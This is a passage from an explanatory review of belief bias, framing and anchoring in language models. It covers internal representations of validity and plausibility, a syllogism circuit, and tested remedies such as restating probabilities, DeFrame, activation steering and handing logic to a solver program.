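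Qwen2.5 was the exception, with 5,580 switches before tuning and about 3,680 after. Its developers had used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. This may explain the difference, but Gupta and colleagues couldn't test it. If that practice spreads, it will be harder to trace a bias to either pretraining or tuning.

These cues are closer to the suggested answers in *FramingQA* than to gain and loss wording. It makes sense that tuning would increase a model's response to them, since it trains the model to give weight to what users write.

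Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tracked arbitrary preferences in Olmo 3 7B through its training. They found that preferences that persisted after rewording were mostly present after pretraining, while those tied to one phrasing grew in number during later training.

### How models represent validity and plausibility

Researchers can also look for the cause of belief bias inside a model. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers for that token. A representation is a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to something, such as whether a statement is true. A hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a concept can correspond to a direction in that space.

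Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for such directions in ten open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. They asked each model whether syllogisms were valid and, separately, whether single statements were true. For each layer, they then calculated

$$v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}}, \qquad v_{\text{plausibility}} = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

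where each $\mu$ is the average hidden state just before the model gives that answer. The first vector points from "invalid" toward "valid", and the second from "false" toward "true".

The validity and plausibility vectors can each be used as a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's hidden state while it runs to push its answer in a particular direction. In the later layers of Qwen2.5 32B, the main model studied, adding or subtracting the validity vector reversed nearly all of the model's validity judgments, and the plausibility vector did the same for its judgments of truth.

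The directions for validity and plausibility overlap. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in the two models that the paper presents in detail. In the same models, the similarity between validity and two control concepts, harmlessness and whether one category contains another, was between −0.17 and 0.13. At a similarity of 0.6, moving a hidden state 10 units toward "true" also moves it 6 units toward "valid".

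Pushing a model toward "true" made it call more arguments valid, as expected if it uses these directions to answer. The plausibility vector could reverse more than three-quarters of validity judgments in at least one layer of every model except Qwen3 4B, where it could reverse about half. The validity vector could also change judgments of truth.

Greater overlap is also associated with a larger bias. The ten models had congruence gaps of 6 to 42 percentage points when they answered directly. Across models and prompts, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a gap about 6 points larger (95% confidence interval 1 to 10 points).

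Part of that relationship may be built into the method. Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the syllogisms by the model's answers instead of the correct ones, and a biased model is more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. The published accuracies imply that about 67% of the arguments Qwen2.5 32B called valid had believable conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. The more biased a model is, the more plausibility its validity vector will therefore contain.

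This can't explain the whole overlap. Asking for a chain of thought cut Qwen2.5 32B's congruence gap from 35 points to 10, but across the models it didn't significantly change the similarity between the two directions. The overlap remains when most of the bias is gone, so overlap alone isn't enough to produce a large bias.

"Valid" and "true" mean nearly the same thing in everyday English, so the shared direction might represent general approval, or readiness to call something correct. The control concepts rule out a direction common to all questions with two possible answers, but not one common to these two words. Repeating the experiment with arbitrary labels, such as "X" for valid and "Y" for invalid, would help distinguish these explanations.

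Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models confuse validity with truth because most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises. The text would then contain few valid arguments for false conclusions, so training on it would do little to separate the two concepts. This explanation is plausible and would trace the confusion to human writing, but nobody seems to have tested it by changing the training text.

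### A circuit for completing syllogisms

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for a circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a small base model from 2019. A circuit is a set of components that is both necessary and sufficient for a task. Most of the components they examined were attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model has 24 layers with 16 heads each.

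The model had to complete arguments of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". It succeeded if it gave C a higher score than B. To find the attention heads involved, the researchers changed the second B to a new letter, which broke the link between the premises. They then restored the original activity of one component at a time and measured how much the preference for C recovered.

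The circuit they found works in four steps:

1. Some early heads continue repeated text. B followed "A are" the first time, so these heads favor B again, which is the wrong answer.
2. Other heads match the second B with the first.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this match to write a signal at the position of C that lowers the score for B.
4. Later heads carry this signal and information about C to the end of the prompt, where C overtakes B.

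The circuit therefore corrects an initial tendency to repeat the first premise. It doesn't resemble the application of a logical rule.

The researchers then replaced the letters with words. One argument with a false premise was "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are", with "blond" as the expected completion. Disabling the circuit still hurt performance, so the model was using it for words too. When they instead disabled every head outside the circuit, performance largely recovered for arguments with true premises, but not for those with false ones.

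They also changed the subject, which is "pilots" in this example. The subject should not affect whether the model prefers "blond" to "people". Changing it had almost no effect on average with letters, but with words it lowered the preference for the expected completion by 0.66 points on the model's internal scale. The effect with words varied widely between arguments. Something the model had learned about particular words influenced the result.

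Kim and colleagues attribute this to additional attention heads that carry world knowledge into the circuit. They infer from these two results that such heads exist, but their main analysis doesn't identify them. GPT-2 Medium had no instruction tuning, so the interference must come from pretraining. A version with further training on argumentative text had almost the same internal pattern.

The task is only loosely related to belief bias, however. "All pilots are people" is one of the premises, so it follows from them just as "all pilots are blond" does. A model that completes the sentence with "people" has repeated a premise, which isn't a logical error. The task also contains no invalid arguments, and belief bias in humans is strongest for those.

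The effect of false premises also varied across models. Llama 3.2 1B correctly completed 81% of arguments with true premises and 70% of those with false ones. Pythia 1B did better with false premises, completing 43% correctly compared with 31% for true ones. Most of the larger models tested had a similar circuit, although in Qwen2.5 the suppression happened at the end of the prompt instead of at C.

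This kind of research requires access to a model's parameters, so it mostly covers small open models. Researchers found the syllogism circuit in models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and the overlap between validity and plausibility in models with up to 32 billion. Many of those models still had a large belief bias when answering directly. Outside researchers can't check whether the two concepts also overlap in the strongest closed models, which show almost no belief bias on plain syllogisms.

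### Framing inside models

There is very little comparable work on gain–loss framing. The nearest study, *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026), examines the difference between a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares someone still owns, and a realized loss, which is final. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized one. This isn't strictly framing, since the two situations really are different, but both effects concern how a description of gains or losses changes willingness to take risks.

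Walsh and Barkett found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separated the two kinds of outcome, even in prompts they hadn't used to find it. Steering along it had no clear effect on risk-taking. Steering toward "realized" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 Swiss francs on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and steering the opposite way also raised it, by 12. The median change was zero in every case. The model represented the distinction but didn't seem to use this representation when choosing a bet. They steered only one layer of one small model, so a different layer or direction might have had more effect.

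*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) constructs steering vectors intended to make Gemma 2 9B more or less likely to gamble. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) uses hidden states to identify how mental-health prompts are framed, but that framing isn't about gains and losses.

Researchers could combine these methods to study the disease problem by comparing a model's hidden states under the two wordings and checking whether "die" shifts them in the direction associated with gambling. If canceling that shift also closed the framing gap, they would have found part of the mechanism. For now, the best evidence about the source of framing effects comes from experiments that swap tuning data without examining the model's internals.

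## What reduces the biases

Most of the remedies that researchers have tested change the prompt, alter the model's hidden states while it runs, or pass part of the problem to another program. Changing the prompt is the easiest of these and the only one available to most users. Removing a bias at its source would require developers to change how they train the model.

### Warnings about bias

The simplest remedy is to tell the model about the bias and ask it to resist. In 2024, Sumita and colleagues tried this with some success on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, testing six biases. The models gave more rational answers when the prompt told them about the bias. The other prompt in the study had little effect.

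A newer test of warnings was less encouraging. In *Cognitive Mirrors* (October 2026), Zaynab Shahid asked each question twice, once plainly and once after a warning that named and defined the bias and told the model to resist it. According to Everything-PR's *AI Bias Warnings* (2026), gain wording raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 percentage points without the warning and 54 points with it. The warning may have helped a little with anchoring. Estimates were 1.9 times as large after a high anchor as after a low one without the warning, and 1.6 times as large with it, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15).

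Shahid's analysis covered only three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B) and ten scenarios per bias. The models all ran at temperature 0, so a warning could make "yes" somewhat less likely without changing the output, as long as "yes" remained the most likely answer. The anchoring result is better described as inconclusive than as negative, because the fall from 1.9 to 1.6, if real, would remove about a quarter of the effect.

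A warning also draws the model's attention to the bias, which might strengthen it. In Bose's study, GPT-OSS-120B showed a large framing gap only when the prompt named the experiment. Bose also found that naming the experiment didn't reduce anchoring on invented quantities, and the estimates moved slightly closer to the anchor. Naming an experiment differs from telling a model to resist a bias, but most warnings do some of both.

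The effect of a general debiasing instruction seems to depend on the bias. *CogBias* tested such instructions on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The instructions greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option in opinion questions, and raised accuracy by 5.9% on questions that invite social stereotypes. But they had almost no effect on order bias when the models compared two items, and they lowered accuracy by 4.4% on questions testing judgment biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy.

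That last result may look worse than it is. For the judgment biases, "accuracy" means giving the same answer as when nothing in the prompt triggers the bias, so an instruction could lower the score just by changing how the model answers in general. Still, it makes sense that warnings help more with some biases than others. A model warned about position bias can ignore the order of the options, but a warning about anchoring doesn't provide the estimate the model would have made without the anchor.

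### Asking for several estimates

When one person guesses a quantity more than once, the average is often more accurate than a single guess. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether this is also true of language models.

Some of the problems tested framing and had a right answer. Suppose 60% of people are in group A and 40% are in group B. One version of the problem gives their success rates as 50% and 40%, and the other gives their failure rates as 50% and 60%. The task in both is to find the overall chance of success, which is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 46%. A model that doesn't convert the failure rates to success rates will answer 54% to the second version.

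Jhang compared four ways of asking, using four models with their reasoning mode off. Some problems required the model to update a probability given new evidence. The table shows averages in percentage points.

| What the prompt asked for | Difference between the two wordings | Error on framing problems | Error on updating problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 9.22 | 7.89 | 5.05 |
| Arithmetic steps, then an estimate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
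| Several estimates | 0.16 | 0.08 | 7.75 |
| Several estimates, each with a weight | 4.04 | 2.13 | 10.51 |

Asking the models for several estimates nearly eliminated the framing effect but made them worse at updating probabilities. Asking them for arithmetic worked better on both, as expected for problems with a right answer that the model can calculate.

The framing averages mostly reflect one model, Gemma 4 26B. The four models' errors averaged 7.89 points, or about 31.6 in total. Asking for weighted estimates cut Gemma's error by 31.5 points, so Gemma must have accounted for nearly all of the original error. The other three models started with almost no error, and asking them for weighted estimates raised it by 2.8 points on average.

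The results seem to have worsened because of the request for weights, not because of how Jhang combined the estimates. Switching between a weighted and an unweighted average of the same estimates changed each measure by less than 0.1 points.

An earlier stage of the study covered biases other than gain–loss framing and included newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Of the 45 statistical tests Jhang planned in advance, only one showed an effect clearly larger than the threshold Jhang had set for a meaningful effect, and that effect was harmful. A model should rate an event's probability at 100% after learning that it happened, but asking GPT-OSS-120B for five estimates instead of one moved its ratings about 10 points further from 100%. The same request moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratings about 4 points closer.

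### Stating the probability both ways

A more direct remedy for framing is to put both descriptions in the prompt. Suppose two users ask about a friend's startup. One mentions a 60% chance of a positive outcome, and the other mentions a 40% chance of no positive outcome. Before each request reaches the model, software can replace the probability with a fuller statement: "There is a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome." Both users then get advice based on the same description.

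Zhang and colleagues call this canonicalization. They compared it with telling the model to work out both probabilities itself and base its advice on them. They tested three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) on 32 scenarios, each at four probability levels.

| Prompt | Recommendation changed with the frame | Rise in risk rating under loss wording (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
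| Conversational request | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| With an instruction to consider both probabilities | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| With both probabilities stated | 6.7% | −0.01 |

The instruction removed about a third of the changes, and stating both probabilities removed about four-fifths. With both probabilities stated, answers still changed 6.7% of the time, which is no more than randomness would produce, since repeating the same conversational request changed the answer 7.1% of the time.

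This success is partly built into the method. If two requests become identical after rewriting, any difference between the answers has to be random. Rewriting removes the differences in wording, so the result doesn't show that the models became better at ignoring them. Removing them may still be enough for a company that runs an advice service.

The rewriting could also discard useful information. A user who writes about the chance of failure may be more worried about losing money than one who writes about the chance of success, and a good adviser might take that into account. A service could keep the user's original message alongside the standard statement of the odds, although some of the framing effect might then return.

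Zhang and colleagues measured the consistency of the advice, not its quality. They note that most of their scenarios don't include enough information about the user's preferences to determine which recommendation is right.

The same approach could work for the disease problem, but both programs would need rewriting. The safe program would become "200 people will be saved and 400 will die", and each outcome of the gamble would also need both numbers. In DeKay's experiment with people, complete descriptions shrank the framing gap but didn't close it, so some of the effect may remain in models too. Simply adding facts is less dependable, since GPT-4o-mini's gap grew when it was given four of Chandramouli and Gernand's information cards.

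Software that does the rewriting can also make mistakes. If a treatment has a 40% chance of full recovery, the other 60% might include partial recovery, so restating this as "a 60% chance of failure" would make the treatment sound worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios avoid this problem because each has only two possible outcomes.

### Considering the opposite framing

Many questions don't contain a probability to restate. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026), which addresses bias about social groups, has the model write the alternative description itself. A model might respond differently to "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men", even though both express the same stereotype. This is a looser kind of framing than in the disease problem, because the two claims aren't strictly equivalent.

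DeFrame has three stages:

1. The model answers the question, then rewrites it with the opposite framing.
2. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly and consistently.
3. It revises its first answer to follow the guideline.

This takes four calls to the model for each question instead of one.

Lim and colleagues tested DeFrame on eight models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. One test asked questions about short stories involving two people from different social groups. The stories leave out the information needed to answer, so the right answer is always "unknown". Without debiasing, the models' answers were about twice as biased on negative questions as on positive ones. DeFrame reduced this difference by 92% on average, and overall bias by 93%.

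Lim and colleagues added the stages one at a time to see which mattered. The table shows the difference in bias between positive and negative questions for Llama 3.1 8B, where zero is best.

| Version | Disability | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | −12.3 | −3.9 | −6.0 |
| The model revises its answer | 2.1 | −5.1 | −1.0 |
| It also writes a guideline | 3.4 | −2.8 | 0.8 |
| It also considers the opposite framing (full DeFrame) | 0.2 | −2.5 | −0.8 |

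For disability and race, most of the improvement came from asking the model to revise its answer. Having it consider the opposite framing removed nearly all of the remaining difference for disability but did little for the other two categories. Although the full method works well, this model's results only modestly support the idea behind it.

A model can also do well on this test simply by answering "unknown" to everything, because that answer shows no bias under either framing. The stories can't show whether a model debiased this way would still give a definite answer when a story contained enough information.

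The method worked less well on a test of open-ended requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of harmful responses fell from 4.7% to 1.7%, but the difference between positive and negative framings fell only from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points. Positively framed requests still produced nearly three times as many harmful responses as negatively framed ones.

### Steering hidden states

Researchers can also use steering vectors against a bias. They subtract some of the direction associated with it from the model's hidden state at a chosen layer:

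$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original hidden state, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. This method doesn't change the prompt, but users of closed models can't apply it themselves.

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, applied activation steering to syllogisms. Steering with a fixed strength reduced the influence of content in some models but not others. The researchers then developed a version that sets the steering separately for each argument by comparing its hidden state with those of stored examples. This improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points in models that had responded poorly to fixed-strength steering, with little harm to their general language modeling ability.

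A fixed push to a model's hidden states may not be enough to correct belief bias. Suppose a biased model rejects valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and accepts invalid ones with believable conclusions. Pushing every hidden state toward "valid" corrects some of the wrong rejections but causes more wrong acceptances. It has the same effect as lowering the threshold for accepting an argument, which doesn't help the model tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

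Erasing the direction for plausibility would treat all arguments alike and favor neither answer, but it would also weaken the signal for validity. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the directions for validity and plausibility overlap, with a similarity of up to about 0.6. At that level, erasing plausibility completely would leave the validity signal with $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$ of its original strength. Some loss may still be worthwhile. Bertolazzi and colleagues built debiasing vectors to separate the two concepts, and these reduced content effects while improving accuracy.

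*CogBias* tested steering on a wider range of biases, but not on gain–loss gambles or syllogisms. To find the steering directions, the researchers compared hidden states under two instructions. For judgment biases, one instruction called similar past examples a reliable guide to the future, and the other called them unreliable. The researchers tried 31 steering strengths at each of three layers in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, using 100 questions for each family of biases.

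At the best settings, steering reduced the bias score by 26% to 32%. Unsteered behavior counts as 0.5, so a typical reduction brings the score down to about 0.36. Choosing the best of 93 settings on only 100 questions probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

The side effects of steering depended on the model. Llama lost less than 1 point on average across 25 tests of general ability. Qwen lost 19.0 points when steered against judgment biases and 10.8 when steered against biases in processing information, but about 1 point or less when steered against the other two families of bias.

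In a control experiment, pushing the models in random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned for one family of biases worked about as well on the others. So most of the benefit didn't depend on finding the right direction. Any strong push may disrupt a model's usual answers, including the biased ones, and Qwen's losses suggest it can disrupt correct answers too.

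### Handing the logic to a program

Belief bias has a remedy that the framing effect lacks. A language model translates a syllogism into symbols, and ordinary software then checks whether it is valid, regardless of its subject.

Consider one of the invalid arguments from 1983: no addictive things are cheap, some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The model replaces the classes with letters:

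- No A are C.
- Some B are C.
- Therefore, some A are not B.

Anything either is or isn't an A, a B and a C, so there are eight possible kinds of thing. A program can check all $2^8 = 256$ combinations of kinds that might exist, looking for one where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It finds one in which every A is a B but not a C, and some other Bs are Cs. In the original terms, all addictive things are expensive cigarettes, and some cheap cigarettes aren't addictive. The argument is therefore invalid, and the believability of its conclusion didn't affect the check.

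A table of the valid syllogistic forms works equally well. It has 24 entries in Aristotle's logic and 15 in modern logic, so someone has to choose in advance which logic to use.

Earlier results suggest how much this could help. GPT-4 correctly translated 87 of Ozeki, Ando and colleagues' 90 English syllogisms. A program given its translations should have got at least those 87 right, as long as the dataset's labels followed the same logic as the program. This would have raised accuracy from 83% to about 97%.

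The SemEval-2026 competition shows that translation can also cause errors. Kartáč and colleagues used a language model to translate the arguments and a theorem prover to check them, and their system was right 95.3% of the time on the English test. The translation method that Akinfaderin and Diallo tested avoided belief bias almost entirely but rejected about half of the valid arguments.

When a model translates an argument and a program checks it, a "valid" result deserves more trust than an "invalid" one, because a faulty translation usually breaks the connection between premises and conclusion. If the model writes "cigarettes" as B in one premise and as D in the next, the program will find no link between them and mark the argument invalid. Making an invalid argument appear valid takes a more specific mistake, such as adding a premise that the argument doesn't use, which Muhamad and colleagues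 observed. An "invalid" result is therefore a good reason to check the translation before rejecting the argument.

Belief bias could also affect the translation. A model that reads "all mammals can walk" might change it to "some mammals can walk" because the original is false. The program would then correctly judge an argument that differs from the original. Replacing familiar words with meaningless ones before translation would reduce this risk, but this requires identifying which words to replace.

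The strongest models already judge plain syllogisms almost perfectly, so a logic program may add little accuracy on them. Its main advantage on these problems is that a person can inspect the translation and the counterexample, which a model's bare answer doesn't provide. The program could also help with harder logic, where models make more mistakes, if the translation stays accurate.

### When nobody has flagged the bias

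The most effective remedies require someone to know what to look for. In the experiments, every scenario contains a probability to restate, and every syllogism comes with a question about its validity. People rarely present their problems to chatbots this clearly.

A service could restate every probability in its users' messages without knowing which probabilities might cause a framing effect. This wouldn't help a patient who writes that "most people do fine after this operation", because the sentence has no number to convert. The service could add "but some don't", though it would have to guess how much to emphasize those words.

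Logic programs face a harder version of the same problem, because arguments in emails and reports seldom have exactly two premises, and writers leave out whatever they consider obvious. The system would first have to notice that the text contains an argument and then fill in the missing premises. Filling them in requires judging what the writer plausibly meant, so belief can influence the result before the program starts. Strict logic is also the wrong standard for some everyday uses of "if" and "or".

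A general prompt doesn't need to name a bias. *Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes asking a model "Could you be wrong?" so that it looks for biases in its own answer. It argues that models learn a great deal about biases, counterarguments and contrary evidence in training, but don't always use this knowledge unless asked. GPT-4o, for example, could describe omission bias (judging harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction) and recognize it in its own output.

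Recognizing a bias afterward is useful, but it doesn't prove that the revised answer is better. A model that readily finds fault with its answers may also reject good ones. A fair test would ask the same question after unbiased answers and count how often the model made them worse. The results for more specific warnings also suggest that a general warning may have limited effect.

A service could instead test for framing directly by having a model write the opposite version of a request, answering both versions and comparing the answers. It wouldn't need to know in advance which requests are vulnerable. In Zhang and colleagues' conversational test, answers to opposite frames differed 34% of the time, so the check would flag about a third of similar requests. Random variation alone would produce about a fifth as many flags. When the answers differ, the service could show the user both, since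 for many of these decisions neither is wrong.
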